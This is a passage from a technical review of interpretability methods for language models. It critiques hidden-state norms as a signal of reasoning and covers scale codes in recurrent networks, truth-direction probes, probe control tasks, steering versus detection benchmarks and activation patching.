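In their slides for the ICML 2026 conference, where the paper was a spotlight, Zhang and colleagues describe the assumptions as verified. The paper itself says that they hold approximately, and some of the approximations are loose:

- The dot product between two different latent directions averages 0.0173. This is small, but a state with 100 equally active latents has 4,950 pairs of them. If every pair had this dot product, the squared norm would be 2.7 times the sum of squares. Positive and negative values normally offset each other, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.
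- The proof omits the constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. If the constant is large, like the (100, 0, 0) in the film-review example, it dominates the norm and the lemma fails.
- In the last quarter of the layers, the base component has a norm of 186.1, the reasoning component 116.9, and their cosine similarity is 0.057. Even this slight overlap makes ‖t‖² − ‖d‖² about 18 per cent larger than ‖r‖². At layer 5 the cosine similarity is 0.31.
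- The constants c₁ and c₂ can be far apart. A reasoning component of norm 6 could come from one latent with activation 6, or from four with activation 3, which add up to 12. With k active latents, the total can vary by a factor of √k. The paper takes k to be the small number active on a single token, but an average over a response includes every latent that was active on any token. For the 668 reasoning latents it identifies, the factor could reach about 26.

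A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the connection it is meant to support, because it attributes the whole difference between the two responses to reasoning. A response with written-out reasoning is also longer and contains more words such as "if", "so" and "but", and these differences also contribute to r. The paper reports that the 668 latents together reproduce the direction of r with a cosine similarity of 0.95, but this is weak support because the researchers chose those latents for being more active in the reasoning responses.

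The theorem does not support the converse inference, that a state with a large norm indicates reasoning. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, a token with a reasoning latent at 3 and a topic latent at 4 has a norm of 5. So does a token with those values swapped, or one with a topic latent at 5 and no reasoning latent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a state can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to their latents, and that the latents can be strongly active in a state whose norm isn't especially large.

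The theorem also concerns the norm of an average state, while the experiments measure the norms of individual tokens' states. These can differ a lot. For example, the states (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have norm 5, but their average, (3, 0), has norm 3.

#### Correlations over layers

The main statistical evidence is a rank correlation, calculated over layers, between the norm and the activation of the reasoning latents. It was 0.86 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, 0.88 for Qwen3-14B and 0.84 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because norms usually grow with depth and so correlate with anything else that grows with depth. For example, if the norms at five layers are 20, 22, 25, 40 and 86, and a latent for cookery has activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then the latent and the layer number both have a rank correlation of 1 with the norm.

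Zhang and colleagues compared the norm with three measures of entropy, but not with the layer number or with latents unrelated to reasoning. One measure, the entropy of the next-token prediction at each layer, had correlations between −0.62 and −0.72 with the reasoning latents. Strong negative correlations are as informative as positive ones, and these would be expected if predictions become sharper with depth. In a later appendix, the total norm rose steadily from layer 27 to layer 34 of Qwen3-8B on all six benchmarks, including a broad test of knowledge, so the rise is not specific to hard reasoning.

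The comparison at a fixed layer is better evidence, because depth cannot explain the difference. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, hidden states had consistently larger norms in responses with written-out reasoning than in direct answers. However, the responses also differ in vocabulary, style and length, any of which could affect the norms. Testing long responses without reasoning, such as stories or lists, would help separate these effects from that of reasoning.

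The paper also suggests why reasoning might lengthen hidden states. In image classifiers, training to predict the right class favors long vectors, because a longer vector makes the prediction more confident. The paper extends this to language models and argues that training increases the norm most for tokens that are hard to predict. However, its formula for this effect omits the final normalization layer. With normalization, doubling the last hidden state leaves every logit unchanged, so the gradient of the loss has no component along the state. Confidence neurons even make predictions less confident by lengthening the final state.

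#### Suppressing tokens with long states

To test whether long states matter, Zhang and colleagues multiplied every state in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1 if its norm exceeded a threshold. As a control, they did the same to the states of an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows Qwen3-14B's percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

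| Share of tokens suppressed per layer | GSM8K, long states | GSM8K, random | MMLU-Pro, long states | MMLU-Pro, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| 0.5% | 92.3 | 95.1 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
| 1% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 50.9 | 60.2 |
| 5% | 33.6 | 61.3 | 24.8 | 41.7 |

Suppressing the long states did more harm than suppressing random ones at every level. The gap was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where suppressing 5 per cent of tokens lowered the GSM8K score from 88.3 to 80.1 for long states and to 85.9 for random ones.

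The result suggests that tokens with long states matter more to the output, since the larger change made to longer vectors doesn't fully explain the harm. Because of normalization, the next block receives the same vector as before, but adding its output turns the shortened state much further than it would have turned the original. If a block adds a perpendicular update of norm 20, a state cut from 400 to 40 turns by 27 degrees, while one cut from 200 to 20 turns by 45 degrees. If updates are of similar size for all tokens, this effect should make random suppression more harmful than suppressing the long states.

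The suppression experiment does not establish that tokens with long states matter because of reasoning. In one example, the model had to work out how much money three friends shared. When 271 of 2,048 tokens were suppressed at random, its text was full of stray words and symbols, but it still reached the correct answer of $120. Suppressing only 91 tokens with long states reduced the text to fragments. A model that can't write coherent sentences will fail at telling a story as well as at reasoning. The randomly chosen tokens also weren't matched to the tokens with long states for word type or position, and the published procedure doesn't exempt the first token, whose state is often extremely long for unrelated reasons.

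#### The paper's further controls

Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with different autoencoder settings and found the same rise in the norm in late layers. This control could not have given a different result, because the norm of a hidden state doesn't depend on the autoencoder trained on it later.

Zhang and colleagues found that the total norm over a whole response was two to three times as high on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as on school maths. The paper attributes this to longer responses. For example, a response of 3,000 tokens with an average norm of 80 has a total of 240,000, while a response of 1,000 tokens with an average norm of 100 has a total of only 100,000. The order of the benchmarks was different on other statistics. Maths problems produced rare but large peaks in the norm, while knowledge questions produced smaller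 peaks more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects a mixture of factors, a more cautious claim than their earlier one that it is a faithful indicator of reasoning intensity.

They also used the norm to improve models. One method runs a layer again on a token whose norm peaks, and it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60 to 70 per cent. Another chooses the candidate response with the strongest norm signal, and it raised accuracy to 66.7 per cent. Dividing the summed norms by the number of tokens worked as well on that test as using the sum, so response length can't be the whole explanation. On a set of factual questions, however, the first method lowered accuracy from 28.8 to 25.2 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the model overthinking questions that only require recall. The gains make norm peaks a useful place to intervene on maths problems, but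 the paper's ablations do not include running the layer again on random tokens, which would show whether the location matters.

A finer measurement than the total norm may be more specific to reasoning. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tracks how hidden states change between tokens and between layers, because totals can hide these changes. Its score separated correct from incorrect solutions on reasoning-heavy tasks, and the underlying pattern was weaker in knowledge-heavy subjects and in models without reasoning training. The total norm, by contrast, was as high on difficult science questions as on difficult maths.

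### Sequences stored by scale

The size of an activation can also carry content in a way that no fixed direction does. The number 3.14 stores the digits 3, 1 and 4 in a single coordinate, each at its own scale:

3.14 = 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.01

One can read the digits of 3.14 by removing the largest part first. Removing 3 leaves 0.14, and removing 0.1 from that leaves 0.04. Adding (7 − 1) × 0.1 to 3.14 changes the middle digit from 1 to 7 and gives 3.74. A threshold can show whether the first digit is at least 4, but no single threshold can separate a middle digit of 1 from a middle digit of 7, because 3.74 lies between 3.14 and 4.14.

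In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code of this kind in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and must store everything it will need later in a single hidden state of fixed size. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. During repetition, each token the network produced became its next input. Networks with 48 hidden-state coordinates repeated 95 per cent of new sequences perfectly, those with 64 repeated 97 per cent, and larger ones repeated all of them.

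The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions. They trained a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced the coordinates for one or more positions with those from another sequence, and checked whether the output changed at exactly those positions. They also tried sets of directions for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the accuracy of both interventions, and of a third based on scale, by number of coordinates.

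| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Directions for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token vector at the position's scale | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The idea for the scale-based intervention came from the networks' gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each coordinate a new token can overwrite. In a network with 1,024 coordinates, the gates closed abruptly and at different positions, which reserved separate coordinates for separate tokens. In one with 64, they all closed gradually together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. To replace the token at position j, Csordás and colleagues therefore added a scaled difference between two learned token vectors:

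h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s(j) = gγʲ + βj + c

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and g, γ, β and c are learned. The intervention is the vector version of changing one digit in a number, such as changing 3.14 to 3.74. With γ and β fixed at 1, accuracy was only 21 per cent, so the intervention depends on learning the right scale for each position.

A miniature version has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and multiplies the scale by 0.4 at each step, the factor in the paper's own toy model. The sequence ABB becomes

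1 × A + 0.4 × B + 0.16 × B = (1, 0.56)

The larger coordinate identifies the first token as A. Subtracting A leaves (0, 0.56), so the second token is B. Subtracting 0.4 × B leaves (0, 0.16), so the third token is also B. This works for any factor below 0.5, because the contributions of all later tokens then add up to less than that of the current token.

The usual measurements, norm and cosine similarity, would miss this code. BAA becomes (0.56, 1), which has exactly the same norm as ABB. ABA becomes (1.16, 0.4), and its cosine similarity to ABB is 0.98 although the last token differs. The information is in the relative sizes of the parts within one state. Multiplying the whole state by a constant doesn't change those proportions, so in principle a code of this kind can pass through a normalization layer.

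Probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed on the real networks. With 64 coordinates, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of the sequences and a nonlinear probe 4 per cent. The information was present, since another probe recovered 97 per cent by identifying one token, subtracting it at the right scale and moving on to the next.

The success of the scale-based intervention does not by itself show that a network uses a scale code, because the intervention also worked on large networks that keep positions in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues think it can imitate those networks' gates by scaling coordinates differently. The case for a scale code in the small networks therefore depends on both the success of this intervention and the failure of the other two. Because the intervention can scale coordinates differently, the code also may not be purely one of magnitude.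 For example, halving the first coordinate of (1, 1) and reducing the second by three quarters gives (0.5, 0.25), which points in a different direction.

A network's small size alone does not produce the code. The researchers also trained networks with 64 coordinates that did not receive their own outputs as input. These networks stored neighbouring pairs in separate directions, and the linear intervention changed those pairs with 95 per cent accuracy. A network that does not receive the previous token as input has much more difficulty subtracting that token to uncover the next one.

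Lee and colleagues list the result among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. It contradicts the hypothesis's claim that a longer vector means a stronger concept, because in this network a longer vector means an earlier position. The network still adds vectors together, and each token still has a characteristic direction, as the hypothesis predicts.

#### Later evidence

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a different recurrent network, an LSTM that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. They measured how much each sound changed the hidden state. The change was largest for the first sound and smaller for later ones, as expected under a scale code. But the further apart two occurrences of the same sound were, the less similar the directions of their changes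 were. An intervention that both shrank and rotated the vector for a sound worked better than either the original scale-based intervention or patching separate directions. A control indicated that the improvement came from the rotation, not the extra parameters.

The same researchers analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people listening to sentences. The response also changed less from one sound to the next as a word went on, even after they controlled for how predictable each sound was. This fits a scale code with or without rotation, but it is only a correlation, and a response that weakens with continued stimulation could produce the same decline.

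Transformers have less need for such a code, because attention can return to the separate hidden state of each earlier token. Csordás and colleagues suspected that it might still appear in transformers, which have to fit many concepts into a limited residual stream, but they did not test this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides some evidence that transformers do not use such a code for position. In five attention heads that write information about a token's position into the residual stream, the norm of the written vector correlated only weakly with position (an absolute correlation of at most 0.31). The vector moved along a smooth curve in two fixed dimensions as the position advanced, so size still mattered as the projection on particular axes.

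That result concerns the position of a single token, so it doesn't rule out transformers storing several items at different scales in one state. State-space models, a newer family of language models, are more likely to use such a code because they compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, as GRUs do. Whether they use one appears to be an open question. Researchers looking for one would need interventions that can vary scale, because interventions that only swapped fixed directions scored almost zero on small GRUs that had learned the task nearly perfectly.

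## Claims that rest on a direction

When researchers claim that a transformer represents a concept, they usually point to a fixed direction in its activations, rather than to a scale code like the one in small recurrent networks. To find the direction, they collect inputs that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with statements such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They recorded the hidden state at the full stop of each statement, because patching had shown that states around that position affect whether the model calls the statement true.

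Two methods for turning such states into a direction are common. Difference of means subtracts the average state without the concept from the average state with it:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new state h is the dot product h·v. A logistic probe instead learns a weight vector w and an offset b that give the probability of the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training minimizes the average loss, which is −log p for inputs with the concept and −log(1 − p) for inputs without it. For the two film reviews, with activations (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0), both methods give the direction (0, 1, 0) because the reviews differ only in the second coordinate.

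### When the two methods disagree

The methods can give different directions when coordinates are correlated. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why with an example about brain recordings that applies equally to hidden states. One coordinate contains a signal s plus noise n, and another contains only the noise:

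x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is 10 or −10 equally often in both groups. The true statements have the states (11, 10) and (−9, −10), and the false ones have (9, 10) and (−11, −10). The difference of means is (2, 0), which correctly locates the signal in x₁. However, no threshold on x₁ separates the groups, because the noise is ten times larger than the signal. The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which equals 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. It weights both coordinates equally in magnitude, but x₂ carries no information about truth and only cancels the noise, so ablating x₂ because of its large weight would remove none of the signal.

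Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction, (1, −1), an extraction filter and the storage direction, (1, 0), an activation pattern. For a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix Σ of the data gives the pattern, up to a constant:

a ∝ Σw

In the example, Σ has rows (101, 100) and (100, 100), so Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0). The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" has the same structure, with "happy" in place of the noise.

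If the two groups have the same covariance matrix C, the best linear classifier has the weights

w ∝ C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction under the same condition, given unlimited data. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the group means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and C has the rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first, even though its mean is the same in both groups. The correlation with the correct label is 0.83 for the first coordinate, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

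The difference of means recovers the pattern only if everything else is balanced between the groups. If n were always 10 for true statements and −10 for false ones, the difference of means would be (22, 20), most of which comes from n. A logistic probe trained on the same data would have the same problem.

### What probe accuracy establishes

A linear probe's accuracy on new inputs is evidence that a concept is linearly readable. Accuracy on the training inputs is very little evidence, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, the probe can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones.

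Accuracy on new inputs can also reflect what the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, fixed across sentences, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

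| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one but could memorize nearly any labelling. Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer, but this could be because word identity is easier to read there.

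*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. The objection matters most when comparing layers, because selectivity penalizes a layer for making word identity easy to read, even if the layer also represents parts of speech well. It matters less when comparing probes on the same states.

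Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes at the layers of the main analysis had a higher AUROC than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

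Testing on new topics helps to rule out other explanations. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities might be detecting probable text, since truth and probability correlate at 0.85 in that set for LLaMA-2-70B. In negated statements about cities the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability were opposed. The models' hidden states must therefore contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

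Random directions are another useful control, especially for steering. If a random vector of the same norm changes the output as much as the concept vector does, the effect is not specific to the concept. Differences between the hidden states of unrelated texts make a stricter control than uniformly random vectors, because they lie along directions in which hidden states normally vary.

### Information that a model does not use

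None of these controls can show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task for which a particular concept was useless. The networks, whose designs predate the wide use of transformers, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. One version of the task included only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer.

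They then trained nonlinear probes to read tense from the networks' sentence vectors. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 per cent when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.9 per cent when it had been trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object.

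Most of the readable tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same recurrent network started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. That is still above chance, and in synthetic tasks networks also encoded properties that were pure noise for the task.

Current language models also contain readable information at places where changing it has no effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, states its confidence in an answer to a trivia question. The prompt contained the question, the model's own answer and instructions for choosing a confidence level such as "Almost certain". Steering along a confidence direction at the line break right after the answer changed the reported level, most strongly in layers 21 to 25.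 Steering at the final colon before the report also changed it, mainly in layers 30 to 35.

Steering, patching and ablation had no effect at the token immediately after the line break, even though probes could predict from that token's state both whether the answer was correct and how confident the model would say it was. The interventions also had no effect at the colon just before the answer, where a probe explained about 20 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75 per cent at the line break. The state at that colon produces the first token of the answer, but the model does not seem to rely on it for the confidence report.

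A null result at one position can mislead, because other positions can hold copies of the same information. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped the final colon from attending to the line break, the reported confidence did not change, although their other experiments showed that the line break mattered. They suspected that the information travelled through the tokens in between, of which there were more than one hundred. With a much shorter prompt, the same intervention changed about 21 per cent of the reports, compared with about 10 per cent in a control.

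*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes some steering failures to a mismatch between a concept's direction and the output. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe detected five families of factual concepts with scores above 0.7, but applying the model's final normalization and unembedding at that layer recovered none of them, and steering with a difference of means had no effect. A match between direction and output can't be a general requirement for steering, because the truth directions in LLaMA-2 work at an earlier token than the one that produces the verdict, so their effect has to pass through attention.

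### Equally accurate directions with different effects

Marks and Tegmark found that two directions can classify equally well but differ greatly in their effect on the output. They asked LLaMA-2 whether statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" were true or false. They then added each direction to the model's internal states for false statements, or subtracted it from the states for true ones. They scored the effect so that 0 means the verdict did not change, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as actual true statements, or the reverse.

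| Training statements and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

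In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference of means had several times the effect of the logistic probe when both came from statements about cities, although their accuracy on the Spanish statements was very similar. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference in effect mostly disappeared.

The example from Haufe and colleagues suggests one reason for such a gap. Adding either (2, 0) or (1, −1) to the state of a false statement raises x₁ − x₂ by 2, so a later block that computes this difference responds equally to both vectors. A block that uses only x₁ receives twice as large a change from (2, 0) as from (1, −1). The steering result is therefore evidence about how later layers use the state, which cannot be inferred from the probe's accuracy.

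The vectors' lengths may also explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. Under this rule, the logistic vector is shorter than the difference of means unless both point the same way. In the example, their lengths are 1.41 and 2.

The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about using steering as evidence. Steering along the direction derived from likely and unlikely text changed many verdicts, even though that direction was a poor guide to truth across topics. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the intervention may have changed the model's estimate of how plausible the statement was. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining readout with steering, which is a stronger test than either alone, but passing both would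 still not separate two concepts that are correlated in the test data.

#### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on 500 concepts in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods had 144 training examples per concept. The detection score is the average AUROC. For steering, another language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 each for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

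| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main axis of differences between paired states | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
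| Main axis of states with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear probe ranked second in detection and second to last in steering. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both tasks, partly from that direction's effect on the output. Its detection score was nearly the same as the probe's, but its steering score was more than five times as high. The rank correlation between detection and steering scores across the nine methods was only 0.33. Choosing autoencoder latents by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

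A classifier that only counted words in the text scored 0.914 in detection. A probe's score of 0.940 on these concepts is weak evidence about the model, because the wording alone is enough to achieve most of that performance.

The steering comparison may understate how well linear probes steer. Wu and colleagues multiplied each steering strength by the largest projection of any state in their data onto the direction. Linear probes often find directions along which states vary little, so their steering vectors would be shorter. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each method, which may have compensated for this.

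#### Where the directions diverge

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence that probes rely on parts of the hidden state with little effect on the output. One experiment restricted the probe to the 128 directions with the greatest capacity to affect later computation. The probe's median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but steering with its direction improved substantially and often worked about as well as steering with the difference of means. Most of the information the probe needed was therefore also available in directions that affect later computation.

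Other researchers measure the angles between directions. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes for the values a text emphasizes had cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.09 with the steering directions, no higher than a random baseline. The paper concludes that detection and control occupy different subspaces.

Two directions can concern the same concept even if their cosine similarity is low. If the noise in the earlier example lay along (10, 1) instead of (1, 1), the perfect decoder would have the weights (1, −10). Its cosine similarity to the signal's direction, (1, 0), would be only 0.10, but adding 2 units along (1, 0) would still turn the decoder's reading from false to true. A better test would be to check whether steering along one direction changes the reading of the other.

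*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also warns against using the angle to predict how well steering will work. For output format, its steering direction was a nearly perfect detector. For hallucination, the steering direction had an AUROC of about 0.7, while a separate detection direction reached 1.000. This contrast shows that detection and steering can need different vectors. However, a poor detector may still point along the concept, as in the noisy example, where the signal lies exactly along (1, 0) but the projection onto that direction is mostly noise.

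### The case for directions

Directions remain a sensible place to start because they are easy to compute. Difference of means needs two averages and a subtraction, with no training, and it had the highest detection score in AxBench with 144 examples per concept.

Directions also often transfer to new data. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. The two sets share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so memorized words can't explain the result. Transfer was weaker when the training set contained only one kind of statement. Adding negations to the statements about cities made the probes better on other negated statements, probably because it stopped them from relying on how closely a city and a country are associated.

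The steering scores of 0.85 and 0.97 for the 13-billion-parameter model show that a direction found this way can also change the output as predicted, on a topic absent from the data used to find it. A random separating direction would be very unlikely to do that.

Learning a truth direction also plausibly helps a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. In such data, knowing whether the earlier statements are true helps to predict the next one. The network quickly memorized individual facts. Only much later did it learn to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. The researchers found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

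### Concepts that need more than one direction

A concept can be readable and in use without having a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, studied the circle of weekdays with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers trained a probe with two outputs to place each day at a point on a circle:

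circle(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), with k = 0 for Monday and k = 6 for Sunday

The first output alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, which are both 0.62, or Thursday from Friday, which are both −0.90. A fixed steering vector also can't move every day forward by one, because the direction from one day to the next changes around the circle. For example, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Thursday moves the state back towards Wednesday.

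To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the hidden state to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole hidden state did. GPT-2 also arranges the weekdays in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

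Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when a concept requires more than one dimension. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be separate one-dimensional concepts if they varied independently, but the two coordinates of a circle could not, because knowing one limits the other to at most two values. The researchers searched 1,000 groups of autoencoder latents in GPT-2 and found circles for weekdays, months and years, but few other clear cases. They could not tell whether such representations are rare or their method missed them.

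A 2026 proposal gives up the assumption that the same directions apply everywhere in activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten local directions. For a state in region k, this gives

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are the local directions and z is the position along them. One region in Llama-3.1-8B contains uses of the word "National". Moving towards its centre promotes words such as "Museum" and "Institute", while its local directions separate sports leagues from political committees and historic registers. A broader concept such as emotion extends over several neighbouring regions.

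Shafran and colleagues tested the regions by changing selected parts of a state and checking whether the output changed as intended. For the continent of a place in Gemma-2-2B, the method scored 85.7, compared with 71.7 for a sparse autoencoder and 84.2 for a leading method that learns a subspace from its effect on the output. Using only the regions' centres left the score at about 86, but it lowered the score from 80 to 39 for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The continent therefore depends mostly on which region the state is in, whereas the option's position depends on where the state lies within its region.

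To steer with a region, they moved the state part of the way to the centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ

The change, α(μₖ − h), depends on the starting state, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. The state-dependent change worked better than autoencoder latents or difference of means in most settings, and it roughly doubled the median score in Gemma-2-2B. Prompting and ReFT-r1 scored higher than it did. The comparison with latents is imperfect because the regions and the latents had different target concepts, each described from its own examples.

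## Claims that rest on activation patching

In a steering experiment, the researcher chooses how far to move a hidden state, possibly farther than any input would move it. Activation patching instead replaces values from a run on one input, the base, with values from a run on another, the source, so the difference between the two runs sets the distance. Suppose the base is "The key next to the counter" and the source is "The keys next to the counter". A common score is the log odds of "are" over "is", which is the difference between their logits. If replacing the state at "key" with the state at "keys" raises this score, later layers respond to something that differs between the two states.

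### What a patch measures

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the score, which gives the change in the score per unit of movement in each coordinate. To first order, moving the state by a vector v changes the score by w·v. Whole-state patching moves the state by Δ, so its effect is

effect of the whole state ≈ w·Δ

Patching along a direction d of length 1 replaces only the projection on d. The base state h becomes h + (d·Δ)d, which gives

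effect along d ≈ w·((d·Δ)d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The factor d·Δ is how far the state moves along d when the input changes, and w·d is how strongly the later layers respond to movement along d. A probe measures only the first factor. Steering by a fixed length a measures only the second, since adding ad to the state changes the score by about a(w·d). Patching measures their product, so a large value of one factor can make up for a small value of the other.

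The two film reviews have the states (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0). If the favourable review is the source, Δ is (0, 2, 0). Patching the first coordinate has no effect, however strongly later layers respond to it, because its value is 100 in both runs. Patching the second coordinate changes the score by twice the second coordinate of w. This change is zero in a model that takes its verdict from an earlier token, because the second coordinate of w is then zero.

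The effect of whole-state patching is known exactly at some places. If a researcher replaces every token's state at one layer, and the inputs are of equal length, the model produces the source run's output, because everything after that layer depends on those states. Replacing the last token's state after the last block has the same result. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call this last state the readout and the change in score at these places the total effect, T. Most experiments patch one token in a middle layer, where later blocks still receive the base states of the other tokens, and the effect can be smaller or larger than T. In Pythia-410M, patching only the adjective and the verb of a film review gave about 120 per cent of T in two layers.

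### Learning the direction from its effect

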